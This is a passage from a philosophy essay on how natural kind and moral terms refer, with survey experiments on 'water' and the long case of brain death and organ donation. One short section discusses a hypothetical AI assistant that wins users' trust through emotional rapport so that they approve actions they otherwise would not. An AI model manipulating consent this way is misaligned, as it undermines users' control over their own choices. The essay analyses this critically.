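A critic might answer that knowing what you ought to do *is* settling what to do, so the visitor has no further question. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" is another factual relation, it will have a Twin version too. If it means making a commitment, then the commitment ends her deliberation, not a piece of knowledge.

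This argument applies to every theory on which moral judgements are beliefs about facts, so it gives no reason to prefer another such theory to Boyd's. It may also trouble fewer people than Clarke-Doane suggests, since most people already care whether others' needs are met and have no interest in what they ought-Twin to do.

### Consequences for re-extension

Research could confirm Boyd's hypothesis and show that the satisfaction of human needs had regulated the use of the word "good" all along. People might then wonder whether it would be good to let hens out of their cages, if doing so left them somewhat worse off and benefited no human being. If causal regulation fixes what "good" refers to, the research may already settle that it would not be good. It may not settle the question, because a cluster leaves some cases open and because Boyd allows clusters to change, so the needs of hens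 might come to belong to this one.

If the word "good" gets its reference from its role in guiding action, research into what has regulated its use does not fully settle what it refers to. Someone could accept every finding and still ask whether the suffering of hens counts against keeping them in cages. The findings would be relevant, since they would show what people have cared about so far and which goods depend on one another. But people who already worry about hens would probably conclude that earlier speakers had left something out.

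## Experiments on how people apply kind and value words

Putnam expected his readers to agree that the XYZ on Twin Earth is not water. Horgan and Timmons expected theirs to agree that an Earthling and a Twin who give opposite verdicts on a killing really disagree. Whether people in general would agree is an empirical question. Psychologists have been studying the first case for thirty years but have studied the second much less.

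### Why people don't call tea water

Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, used four experiments with 159 undergraduates to test whether people decide to call a liquid water by how much H2O they think it contains. If they do, they should estimate that the liquids they call water contain more H2O than the liquids they call something else. On average, though, the students thought that tea was 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent. They also judged that most of the other liquids not called water were more than half H2O.

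Malt's other tasks suggested that people pay attention to what a liquid is used for, where it is and where it came from. The students considered a kind of water more typical the more central they thought it was to human life, and this predicted typicality better than their estimates of its H2O content. Malt concluded from the students' reactions to sentences about various liquids that "water" may have a strict sense, which covers only H2O, and a more common one, which covers mixtures.

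The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea *is* water, and that we call it tea because the more specific name is more useful. A guest who asks for water and gets tea can fairly complain, even though the cup contains mostly water. This is a good defence of Putnam, who was not trying to predict what people call their drinks. The liquids in Malt's experiments also all contained some H2O, so the experiments could not show what people would call a liquid with none.

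Malt acknowledged that chemists might think about water differently. In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) repeated most of the tasks with Italian chemists and laypeople. They first asked other volunteers to name kinds of water, and several said white spirit, because its Italian name, *acquaragia*, contains *acqua*, the word for water. About 90 people then estimated how much H2O was in various liquids. Their average estimates were as follows.

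| | Liquids called water | Other liquids |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69% | 51% |
| Chemists | 96% | 68% |

The true average for the other liquids was about 76 per cent, so the laypeople's estimates were far off. In both groups, ratings of how typical a kind of water was correlated strongly with ratings of how central it was to human life (correlations of 0.87 and 0.80), but did not correlate reliably with estimates of H2O content. Among the chemists, those estimates slightly improved the prediction of typicality once centrality was taken into account.

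The chemists differed more clearly from laypeople in two other tasks. In one, 20 people from each group rated how similar pairs of waters were. Muddy water clustered with puddle water in both groups' ratings, but salt water, sulphurous water and swimming pool water formed their own cluster only in the chemists' ratings. Mazzuca and colleagues suggest this is because each contains a well-known chemical. In the other task, 62 chemists and 48 laypeople were equally willing to accept that such liquids were types of water, but the chemists were more willing to add that they were "only partly water". So learning chemistry seems to give people a second, stricter way to talk about water without replacing the first.

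### A liquid that only looks like water

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested cases like Putnam's. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read one story about a liquid, a metal or an animal. In one version, the substance or animal had all the observable properties of water, gold or tigers but a different inner nature. Participants chose whether to say that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was a member in one sense but, in another sense, ultimately not truly a member.

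| Looks the same, differs inside | Both, in different senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Only a quarter of the participants gave Putnam's answer about water. When the liquid neither looked nor tasted like water, 81 per cent said that it was not water, so people were not choosing the complicated answer simply because it sounded thoughtful. (Some may have been, since 15 per cent chose it even then.)

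In a second experiment, 182 participants rated the two halves of the complicated answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the thing looked right, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that in a sense it belonged to the kind and 4.39 for the claim that in a sense it did not. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

Context also affected the answers. In a further study of 456 people, Tobia and colleagues told some that a university had to provide its science students with water for a practical test, and others that a town required residents to get approval before filling home pools with water. Those who read about the town were more inclined to call the Twin Earth liquid water. In a story about salmon genetically modified to grow all year round, people were also more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. This was true of 150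 people recruited online and of 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so a lack of education probably doesn't explain the effect.

Tobia and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that people have two separate criteria for belonging to a natural kind, one based on deep causes and the other on observable properties. Putnam had said that which properties are important depends on people's interests, so the effect of context would not have surprised him. But the stories may have encouraged the two-sided answer by giving readers two purposes and a different answer for each. Each story in which the thing looked right ended with scientists reporting that it belonged to a different scientific category, and that the difference did not matter for any purpose other than scientific classification.

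In three experiments described in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä found that ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. Their judgements were also graded, in proportion to how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. These results do not fit Putnam's view, and they resemble a weighted cluster more than a choice between two senses. However, average answers can look graded even when most individual answers are not. The researcher who wrote the stories that Tobia and colleagues borrowed asked people directly whether the things belonged to the kinds. The average answer was near the middle of the scale, but most individual answers were near one end or the other.

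In *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), Haukioja and colleagues later tested the idea that natural kind terms have two senses with 600 people. They described new samples that looked the same as a familiar kind but had a different structure, and used three sets of questions to find out whether people counted the samples as members. The answers did not match what one would expect if "water" were ambiguous, but were consistent with the view that only the underlying essence matters.

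Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, defend the idea of two readings with a different sort of evidence. One of their stories concerns the catoblepas, a bull-like animal in medieval books whose head was supposedly too heavy to lift. Nothing fits the description, but the reports probably came from people who had seen wildebeest. Participants were more inclined to agree that catoblepas are wildebeest than that catoblepas exist. Since wildebeest exist, this result is hard to explain if participants used the word in one sense throughout.

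Answers vary between countries too. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a ten-country study by Edouard Machery and others. In it, Indian and Indonesian participants were less likely than Americans to treat structure as deciding whether something is water, but more likely to say that lemons that had come to resemble oranges were still lemons. People in the same country may therefore rely on hidden nature for fruit and on appearance for liquids.

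Together, these experiments count against the claim that nearly everyone shares Putnam's reaction. They do not show which theory of "water" is right, because people give quite different answers when the question changes slightly.

### Judging whether features hang together

In all these stories, one hidden property conflicts with everything people can observe. Boyd's account raises the possibility that people instead judge whether a thing belongs to a kind by whether its properties fit together as their causes would lead one to expect. Rehder's *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets* proposes such a theory, in which people have a causal model of a category and count a thing as a member to the extent that the model would be likely to produce it.

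Rehder tested the theory by teaching students about invented categories. One was a kind of shrimp from Lake Victoria that tended to have high levels of a neurotransmitter, a long-lasting flight response, an accelerated sleep cycle and a heavy body. Students learned that some of the features caused others, then rated how well various combinations of features fitted the category. They tended to give higher ratings when a cause and its effect were both present or both absent than when one occurred without the other.

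A simple example with made-up numbers shows how this differs from counting features. Suppose that 75 per cent of the shrimp have a lot of the neurotransmitter. Of these, 84 per cent have the long flight response, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The probabilities of the four possible shrimp are then:

- both features: 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.63
- the neurotransmitter only: 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.12
- the flight response only: 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05
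- neither feature: 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

On Rehder's theory, a shrimp with neither feature is a better member of its category than a shrimp with only one, although simply counting features would rank it last.

This way of classifying shrimp may seem odd, because lacking both features is poor evidence of belonging to the kind if most other shrimp in the lake also lack them. Suppose that each feature occurs independently in 10 per cent of the others, and that the two groups are equally common. A shrimp with neither feature then has only about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to the kind, compared with 57 per cent for a shrimp with just the neurotransmitter. Psychologists have since found that people can reason in either way, depending on whether they are asked how consistent a thing is with a category or whether it is a member.

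The shrimp results are good evidence that people do not treat a category as just a list of features when they know what causes what. But the students believed what the experimenter had told them about the causes, whereas most people who talk about well-being or justice have only a vague idea of what causes good things to occur together. The networks in Rehder's theory also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent the mutual support that Boyd and Bishop describe.

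### Scientists and mothers who fall short of an ideal

Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013), in *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation*, call a concept "dual character" if it has two criteria for membership, one consisting of concrete features and the other of the abstract values that those features serve to realize. The concept of a scientist is an example. Many people would say that a woman who runs experiments all day and publishes the results, but doesn't care whether they are true, is obviously a scientist, but that in a deeper sense she isn't. A farmer who has never been inside a laboratory but tests every belief against the evidence isn't a scientist by the concrete criterion, though he might be called a true scientist.

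Knobe and colleagues tested seven concepts: scientist, art, criminal, teacher, rock music, mother and love. When something had the concrete features associated with a concept but did not fulfil its value, people judged that it was a member of the category in one sense but not in another. For example, they agreed that a woman who looks after her children only to seem caring is clearly a mother in a sense, but that ultimately she is not a mother at all. In a final experiment, the researchers built artificial concepts that also combined concrete features with a value, and people reacted to these in the same way.

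Neither Putnam's account nor Boyd's describes this pattern well. Nobody has to examine the woman's cells or genes to know that she falls short of the ideal. If love for one's children were one more property in a weighted cluster, we would expect people to call her a borderline mother, much as a man who is 5 feet 11 inches tall is borderline tall. Instead, they seem to apply two standards, and she clearly meets one and clearly fails the other. Tobia and colleagues suggest checking this interpretation by asking whether people would also agree that there is a sense in which the man is really tall and another in which he is really not. If they would, agreeing with both halves of such a sentence is weaker evidence of two standards.

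Phillips and Plunkett (2023) raise a broader doubt, arguing from three studies that the pattern comes from general features of language and does not require a special class of concepts. "Ultimately" and "truly" do invite people to think of an ideal, and people can find one for nearly any noun. Keiser argues instead that the nouns at issue do have two senses, because French and Spanish mark the difference. The two views are partly compatible. Even if no special concepts exist, people plainly understand what it means to fail as a mother while remaining one.

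The ideal attached to a word need not be worth pursuing. *True Traitors and False Friends* points out that nearly all the examples in the literature have a positive ideal, such as the pursuit of knowledge, and surveys concepts whose ideal is negative. A man who accidentally passes secrets to the enemy is perhaps a traitor in a sense, but he is not a true traitor, which is to his credit.

### Happiness and moral disagreement

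Most of these words name roles and practices. Happiness is closer to the concepts that Boyd and Bishop discuss. In 2011 the psychologist Jonathan Phillips and two colleagues described to participants a woman who nearly always felt cheerful and satisfied. Participants were less willing to call her happy if she spent her time chasing celebrity than if she was bringing up children who loved her, even though her feelings were the same in both descriptions. When the woman felt bad and participants were asked whether she was unhappy, the quality of her life mattered much less.

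This suggests that people judge happiness by more than how someone feels. But a cluster theorist could explain the result differently. Readers may have guessed that the celebrity's good mood would not last, and that the mother's friends, habits and affections would sustain hers. In Bishop's terms, they may have thought that the mother had the stronger network. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell readers that both women's feelings would last for the rest of their lives.

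A few experiments on moral words come close to testing people's reactions to Moral Twin Earth. In 2011 the philosopher Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked students about two people with opposite opinions of an action, such as stabbing a passer-by to try out a new knife. When both people came from the students' own culture, the students tended to agree that at least one of them must be wrong. They agreed less when one came from an isolated tribe, and tended to disagree when one was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship whose main goal was to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

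Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe reported in 2018 that people sometimes say that two speakers disagree about a moral question but deny that at least one of them must be saying something incorrect. Horgan and Timmons's argument against Boyd depends on people accepting both that the Earthling and the Twin disagree and that they can't both be right. If people accept only the first, the disagreement is weaker evidence that the two planets' words refer to the same property.

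A defender of Horgan and Timmons can fairly object that the Pentars are much less like us than the Twins are. Students who read about a being that cares only for pentagons may doubt that it has moral opinions. Participants in both experiments also didn't learn which property had regulated each community's words, so neither experiment tested whether people think a moral word refers to the property that regulates its use.

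Researchers have also surveyed people about how objective they take morality to be. In one survey, people saw moral progress, knowledge and error as less objective than their counterparts in science, and about as objective as those in matters of convention or taste. Philosophers and philosophy students gave similar answers. However, it is hard to ask such questions without also measuring something else, such as how strongly people condemn the action in the example. Hopster, who examines what this research implies for theories of ethics, notes that critics consider surveys poorly suited to studying what people are committed to on reflection.

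There is therefore little evidence that value words work like "water". In the experiments on water, at least some people gave up a familiar word when they learned about a chemical structure. A comparable experiment on kindness might tell people that nearly all the acts they call kind share a brain process, and then describe a nurse who sat up all night with a frightened patient but lacked that process. Probably few people would conclude that the nurse had not been kind. A cluster fits happiness better, since people seem to expect good feelings to come with a certain sort of life. What people call the deeper sense of "mother" or "scientist" involves an ideal. Justice may involve one too, because a court can follow every procedure and still convict an innocent woman, and some people would say that the trial was just in one sense but not truly just. This is a guess, since justice was not among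 the seven concepts that Knobe and colleagues tested.

### From usage to what a concept should cover

Even if future surveys were much larger and everyone gave the same answers, Putnam could still deny that the answers settled what "water" applies to. A survey in 1750 could not have found that people used the word for H2O, because nobody had heard of H2O. Tobia and colleagues consider the related reply that "water" may be more like "ribosome" than like "the". Most people's opinions about ribosomes are poor evidence of what the word means, because they defer to biologists. The graduate students' answers are only weak evidence against this reply, since none of the students was in a chemistry department.

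Surveys can also fail to measure what they are supposed to. Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, examined the stories that researchers had long used to find out how people think proper names refer. Their experiments suggest that participants' responses to these stories never tracked this. Devitt and Porter recommend testing theories of reference against how people use words rather than against their intuitions about reference. For instance, we could watch whether buyers who order salmon send back a modified fish, instead of asking them whether it is salmon.

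A regulator deciding whether shops must label modified salmon can learn from surveys what shoppers will assume when they read "salmon" on a packet. This matters because a label that most people misunderstand is a bad label. But the regulator must also decide whether shoppers have a right to know how the fish was bred. Even with better methods, a survey showing that most shoppers call the fish salmon would not settle that question.

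The gap is wider for moral words, because people's use of them may reflect mistakes that others want to correct. If a survey in a slave society had found that hardly anyone applied "unjust" to slavery, a historian could have used it to describe how people there used the word. But a slave who said those people were wrong would not have been misunderstanding the language.

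## Applying a concept when its properties come apart

A diamond grown in a laboratory has the same crystal structure, hardness and sparkle as one that formed underground more than a billion years ago. Before laboratories could make gems, jewellers never had to ask whether a diamond must come out of the ground, because every gem diamond did. For many concepts, people eventually find a case like this, which has only some of the properties they had always found together. The microstructural account and the cluster account differ on how to apply a concept in such cases.

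For a microstructural kind, people find the structure that the familiar samples share and then test the new thing for it. Familiar diamonds consist of carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Laboratory-grown stones have the same lattice, so they are diamonds, while cubic zirconia, which looks much the same to most buyers, is not. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission removed the word "natural" from its definition of a diamond. It still expects sellers to say when a stone comes from a laboratory, since many buyers care.

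For a property cluster kind, there is more to do:

1. List the properties that have usually gone together.
2. Find out what held them together.
3. Check which of the properties and causes are present in the new case.
4. Ask which of them the concept's purposes depended on.

In the 1890s, German courts had to decide whether people who tapped electricity without paying were thieves. In a typical theft, someone takes a solid object without permission, the owner loses it and the thief gains by it. Tapping electricity fits this description except that electricity is not a solid object. Germany's highest court ruled that electricity was not a "thing" in the sense of the criminal code, so parliament had to create a new offence in 1900. In 1921, the Dutch supreme court ruled that a dentist who had stopped his meter with a knitting needle could be guilty of theft, because electricity has value and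 the company had lost what the dentist gained.

In the Dutch ruling, the concept of theft applied to electricity even though nobody could pick it up, because everything that laws against theft were meant to protect was still at stake.

Sometimes a new case shows that a concept needs refining. In the eighteenth century, rescuers learned to revive some people who had stopped breathing under water. Doctors concluded that someone who has stopped breathing may still be alive, and that death requires a loss that cannot be undone, rather than that the dead could return.

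A concept splits when different purposes depend on properties that no longer go together. Until the 1980s, a woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother. Since then, some women have carried a child conceived from another woman's egg. A doctor asking about inherited disease needs to know about the woman who provided the egg, and a midwife needs to know about the woman who is pregnant, so people now distinguish genetic from gestational mothers.

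Sometimes no purpose favours either answer. Viruses evolve, but they reproduce only by using the machinery of a living cell. Biologists who agree on these facts still disagree about whether viruses are alive, and no treatment depends on the answer. This may well be a case of extensional indeterminacy.

### How ventilators changed the signs of death

For most of history, people who died lost their breathing, their heartbeat and all brain function within minutes of each other. The brain stem drives breathing, breathing supplies the heart with oxygen, and the heart pumps blood to the brain, so when one of these stops, the others soon stop too. This is a clear example of the mutual support that Boyd's definition describes. Because the losses happened so close together, nobody had to decide which of them was death.

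In the mid-twentieth century, mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep the heart and lungs working without the brain (Clinton 2025, *Defining Death Anew*). The ventilator maintains the breathing that the brain stem normally controls, and the heart, which has its own pacemaker, can keep beating as long as it gets oxygen. A patient whose brain has permanently stopped working may therefore be warm, digest food and heal wounds, but will never again be conscious or breathe unaided.

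In 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed that doctors regard such patients as dead. Its criteria for recognizing them included the absence of brain stem reflexes (such as the narrowing of the pupils in bright light), the inability to breathe without the machine, and a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity).

According to Clinton, the committee's main reasons were practical. Keeping these patients on ventilators burdened families and was expensive for hospitals. Doctors also had no accepted way of withdrawing a ventilator from a living patient in a coma, a problem that did not arise if the patient was already dead. Surgeons had also begun to transplant organs, which deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing, and they could remove healthier organs from a donor whose heart was still beating.

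One of these reasons has become weaker. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in the Karen Ann Quinlan case that a guardian could have life support withdrawn from a living patient. After that, doctors had less need to declare a patient dead in order to stop treatment. They still had to declare death before vital organs could be removed for transplant, because surgeons follow the "dead donor rule", which forbids removing them from anyone who is still alive.

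In May 1968, before any American state had legally recognized brain death, a Black man named Bruce Tucker reached hospital in Virginia with a brain haemorrhage after a fall. About twenty hours later, surgeons removed his heart and kidneys without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death, but the surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead when they operated. By then Kansas had passed the first American law recognizing brain death, at the request of a transplant programme. It gave two definitions of death, one based on circulation and one on the brain, and critics complained that this made death sound like two different things.

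### Which losses mattered

Doctors and philosophers in the 1970s agreed fairly well about which functions these patients had lost but disagreed about which losses amounted to death. Clinton describes three main camps.

Robert Veatch thought consciousness was the most important thing about a human being, so someone who had permanently lost it was dead even if the body lived on. On this view, patients in a permanent vegetative state, who breathe without help and open their eyes, would be dead. The philosopher Richard Roelofs objected that a frog survives the loss of much of its brain, and saw no reason why people should be different. Elizabeth Linehan added that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than the reverse. She doubted anyone could be sure that a partly working brain had no consciousness.

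At the other extreme, the neonatologist Paul Byrne and two colleagues argued in 1979 that doctors could be certain of death only if the whole brain had been destroyed, because a brain that had stopped working might in principle start again. In practice, their standard would have classed nearly every patient on a ventilator as alive.

Most doctors settled between these positions and required the loss of all brain function, in the brain stem as well as the higher brain. This standard is an appealing compromise because a patient who meets it has lost both consciousness, which was Veatch's concern, and the ability to breathe, so nobody has to bury a body that is still breathing. People can accept the compromise for these reasons without agreeing on what death is.

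Roelofs thought they did not need to agree on that. He separated whether brain death *is* a kind of death, as a square is a kind of rectangle, from whether doctors should *treat* it as death. Beecher made a similar distinction between defining death and setting criteria for it. This was convenient for hospitals, but it is harder for a surgeon to accept as advice. If the dead donor rule matters because it is wrong to kill people for their organs, surgeons need to know whether their donors are dead, not just whether colleagues have agreed to treat them as dead.

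### The American law and the hypothalamus

In 1981 the body now called the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, published the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Clinton reports that the drafters avoided explaining how the two standards are related because they wanted every state to accept the act. It is now law in 37 states, and the others have broadly similar rules.

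Defenders of brain death argued at the time that the brain holds the body together, and that without it a ventilator could delay the collapse of the other organs only briefly. This was a claim about a homeostatic mechanism, and it turned out to be largely wrong. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which the heart had kept beating for at least a week after the diagnosis. One boy's body survived for some twenty years. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, notes that the mistake became clear during the later attempt to revise the act, which had rested on this view.

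The wording of the act causes another problem. The hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, controls the release of several hormones, including one that makes the kidneys retain water. In many patients who pass every standard test for brain death, it keeps doing this. Taken literally, the act implies that these patients are alive, since they have not lost *all* functions of the entire brain. But the guideline that the American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies issued in 2023 allows doctors to declare them dead.

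Jahi McMath's case shows how much can depend on this. In December 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old McMath brain-dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains that people there with a religious objection to brain death can require doctors to use the older standard of heartbeat and breathing. McMath went through puberty in New Jersey, which suggests that her hypothalamus was still working. Her heart stopped in 2018, and she has two death certificates, more than four years apart.

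*Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes several proposals for ending the mismatch between the act and medical practice. Ariane Lewis and colleagues wanted the law, like the guideline, to allow a declaration of death even if hormones were still being released. Another group would have required permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness, the ability to breathe and brain stem reflexes, without mentioning the rest of the brain. Some physicians would abandon brain death, and legal scholars have suggested calling it a legal fiction, a status the law assigns for practical reasons.

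The National Catholic Bioethics Center opposed a narrower definition in *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act*. It argued that the new wording would allow doctors to declare patients in a persistent coma dead, even though a coma by definition indicates brain activity. But the wording also required patients to have lost their breathing and reflexes, and most people in a coma don't meet that requirement. Still, the proposal would have openly allowed the law to count people with some brain activity as dead.

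The Uniform Law Commission could not reach a consensus and paused its work indefinitely in 2023. NYU Langone reported that Lewis surveyed 41 organizations and found that most of the medical ones wanted the law changed to match medical standards. The law and the guideline still differ. Defenders of current practice point out that the act requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards, so it seems to support both readings.

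Both sides know that the hypothalamus can go on releasing hormones, so more medical research would not settle the question. We have to ask whether this was one of the functions that mattered. Families have never judged whether someone was alive by how well the person's kidneys retained water. But if the brain was supposed to matter because it coordinates the rest of the body, controlling the balance of salt and water is a much better example of that than narrowing the pupils, which doctors do test. It seems more honest to defend the guideline by saying that consciousness and breathing matter and hormones do not. That is a reasonable defense, but it is not the one the drafters of the act gave.

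Families have begun to challenge the tests as well as the diagnosis. In 2026 the parents of a two-year-old girl who had been in a drowning accident sued to stop a Houston hospital from testing whether she was brain-dead. A state representative who supported them said that "this is not settled science" (Ma, 2026, *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*). The tests could have shown whether the girl had reflexes or could breathe, and in that sense the science was fairly settled, but they could not have settled whether a child who has lost these abilities is dead. In August, ABC News reported in *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026) that she had been taken off life support and died.

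### Chiong's case for doing without a definition

Participants in the debate over defining death have usually assumed that it should follow the order James Bernat and two colleagues set out in 1981. Philosophers first define death, doctors next find a criterion that shows when the definition is met, and then they design tests for the criterion. If no definition survives criticism, the criterion has no basis.

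Winston Chiong, a neurologist and philosopher, rejected this order in *Brain Death without Definitions* (2005). Chiong argued that every proposed definition fails for some cases, and that we should expect this if life has no single essence. Living people are typically conscious at times, respond to their surroundings, breathe, keep their blood circulating and resist decay. These properties support one another and nearly always go together, so the word "alive" works well even though no single one defines it. Chiong's view closely resembles Boyd's account of health.

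On such a view, a patient with no brain function who is on a ventilator has some of the properties and lacks others, and the ordinary concept of death may not settle the case. Chiong regarded brain death as a refinement of a vague concept. People are free to draw a precise line through a vague area if they don't reclassify the clear cases. A criterion is unacceptable if it implies that a cold body in a mortuary is alive or that a patient who breathes, sleeps and wakes is dead. Veatch's proposal has the second implication, which is a good reason to reject it.

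Chiong's argument explains why decades of work on definitions have not produced agreement, and how doctors could be justified in using a criterion before anyone has defined death. It is less helpful about where to draw the line between life and death, because several possible lines classify all the clear cases the same way. By one, Jahi McMath was dead from 2013, and by another she was alive until 2018. Boyd advised describing borderline cases in detail and not insisting on an answer. Hospitals cannot follow this advice completely, because doctors have to decide whether to keep treating a patient, and the law requires a date of death to establish when a spouse was widowed.

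### Arguments for a single defining property

Clinton describes death as a biological process with many intermediate stages, which society treats as a single moment because so much depends on it. Many people, however, think that death cannot be vague. "Death accepts no modifiers," wrote Rubenstein (2009), who also insisted that there is only one death, and that it either has occurred or has not. This expresses well what a family at a bedside wants to know, but it is a weak argument, because we can need a yes or no answer even when there isn't one.

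A better argument is that one property explains why the others matter. In the 1980s Bernat proposed a law that would have defined death as the loss of all brain function and treated a stopped heart as evidence of it. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries twice, counting a statement as agreed if at least 75 per cent accepted it. The experts agreed that death should be defined in a similar way, as the permanent absence of brain function, whether a brain injury or a lack of blood flow causes it. When an adult's heart has stopped after the withdrawal of life support, doctors should wait at least five minutes before declaring death, because by then circulation will not restart by itself and the brain will get no more blood.

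This would make death rather like gold. For centuries people judged death by the pulse and the breath, just as they judged gold by its colour and weight, and on this view they were detecting the loss of brain function without knowing it. But before ventilators, the brain and the circulation always stopped for good within minutes of each other, so someone could equally well say that "dead" had always applied to people whose circulation had stopped. Gold is different because its atomic number explains its colour and weight but they do not explain its atomic number, whereas failure of either the brain or the heart causes the other to fail.

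The proposed property also isn't quite a single property. "Brain function" may or may not include the release of hormones, and Procaccio and colleagues cite an earlier definition that lists the capacity for consciousness and the functions of the brain stem. Absence of brain function also can't be what death is in general, because jellyfish die and have no brains.

The word "permanent" raises another difficulty. The American drafting committee had considered using it in place of "irreversible", according to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022). Procaccio and colleagues call the loss of a function permanent if the function will not come back by itself and nobody will restore it. Suppose two patients' hearts stopped five minutes ago and their bodies are in the same state. A team is about to resuscitate one successfully, while the other has asked not to be resuscitated.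 By this standard, only the second is dead. Boyd's theory allows a classification to depend on circumstances in this way, but it is strange that a person's death could depend on what other people intend to do.

The panel's agreement is evidence of what specialists think. But nearly three quarters of its members had worked with organ donation or transplantation for at least ten years, and other specialists might weigh the properties differently. The panel also agreed much less about practical details than about principles.

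### Restarting the blood of the dead

A newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion, also keeps blood circulating in a body without a working brain, but it begins after the heart has stopped. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) describes how surgeons use it after doctors have withdrawn life support and declared the patient dead. A pump restores blood flow to the heart, liver and other organs to keep them healthy for transplantation, and surgeons clamp the vessels to the head to keep blood away from the brain.

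The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that doctors declare the donor dead because circulation has stopped for good, and then restart it. If death is the loss of circulation, her objection is hard to answer. If death is the loss of brain function, restarting circulation can be acceptable as long as no blood reaches the brain. For thousands of years both criteria were met in every death, but now whether surgeons are operating on a living person depends on which one we choose.

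Part of the dispute is factual. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon, told NPR that teams had seen signs of life when blood reached the brain. The American transplant network approved its first national policy on the procedure in November 2026, to take effect on 6 December. It calls for surgeons to cut the vessels to the head as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamps drains away. Critics reply that most surgeons already do this. Better clamps could remove Morgan's worry, but Ross's would remain even if every operation went perfectly.

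One response is to split the concept of death. The law could use one event to determine when doctors may stop treatment, another to determine when surgeons may take organs, and a third to determine when a spouse is widowed. To some extent it already does this, since doctors may stop treating many patients who are still alive. Separating the remaining questions would make it clearer what people disagree about. It would also mean telling the public that surgeons may take hearts from people who count as dead only for the purpose of donation, and many donors might then change their minds.

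### Consent without coercion

Consent is a value concept whose properties can similarly occur without one another. When a patient consents to an operation, she usually says yes, understands roughly what will happen, and decides for reasons of her own. These properties occur together mainly because people tend to refuse what they do not want, and because those who want to change their minds usually have limited time and skill.

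Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that AI could separate properties of consent that usually occur together. An assistant designed to ask permission before it acts might become good at building emotional rapport, because users who trust it are easier to help. Those users might then approve things they would never have approved otherwise. They would have given explicit approval without being forced, but their choice may have been manipulated. Spizzirri concludes that the concept of consent has split and that such manipulated consent is a new ethical category.

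Courts dealt with similar cases long before this technology existed. In 1887 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of Miss Allcard, who had joined a religious sisterhood and given its superior most of her money. Although she had not been tricked or threatened, the judges held that the superior's influence over her was so great that the gifts could be set aside. Allcard still lost, because she had waited too long to sue. So lawyers had already considered what to do when someone approves of something without freely choosing it, and had decided that approval was not enough.

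They had a good reason. We ask for people's consent so that they can control what happens to their bodies, money and time. Approval matters because it is normally a sign that they are exercising that control. If someone can produce approval without the control, getting it no longer serves its purpose. The concept seems to carry over to Spizzirri's assistant without much change, and it requires the unmanipulated choice.

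It is much harder to say when influence becomes manipulation. A good friend's warmth also makes us more willing to take her advice, and we do not think this spoils our decisions. It seems relevant whether the user would still approve after learning how the assistant won her trust, and whether the advice serves her interests or someone else's. These considerations may conflict, and then there may be no fact about whether she consented.

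### LaPorte on discovery and decision

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte thinks that even scientists settle the extension of old words by decision more often than philosophers admit. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte (2004) argues that zoologists changed the meaning of "fish", whereas the familiar view is that they discovered that whales had never been fish and that earlier speakers who called them fish were wrong. In his view, the sentence "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague until scientists made the word more precise in a way that made the sentence true.

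LaPorte can hold this without returning to description theories. He accepts that people often attach a name to a kind through samples. In 1905 Henry Fairfield Osborn named *Tyrannosaurus rex* as the species to which a particular fossil belonged. Because he specified a species, the name could not refer to dinosaurs in general. But samples often belong to several kinds that fit what the first speakers had in mind about equally well. Scientists discover these kinds through research and then choose one, using information the first speakers could not have anticipated.

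Darwin's theory is a good example, which a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews singles out. Naturalists had assumed that a species included all the relatives of its members. If all living things are related, this condition implies that there is only one species and that no species has ever evolved into another. Biologists could have accepted these conclusions, but they dropped the condition and kept the word "species", which was useful for telling tigers from lions.

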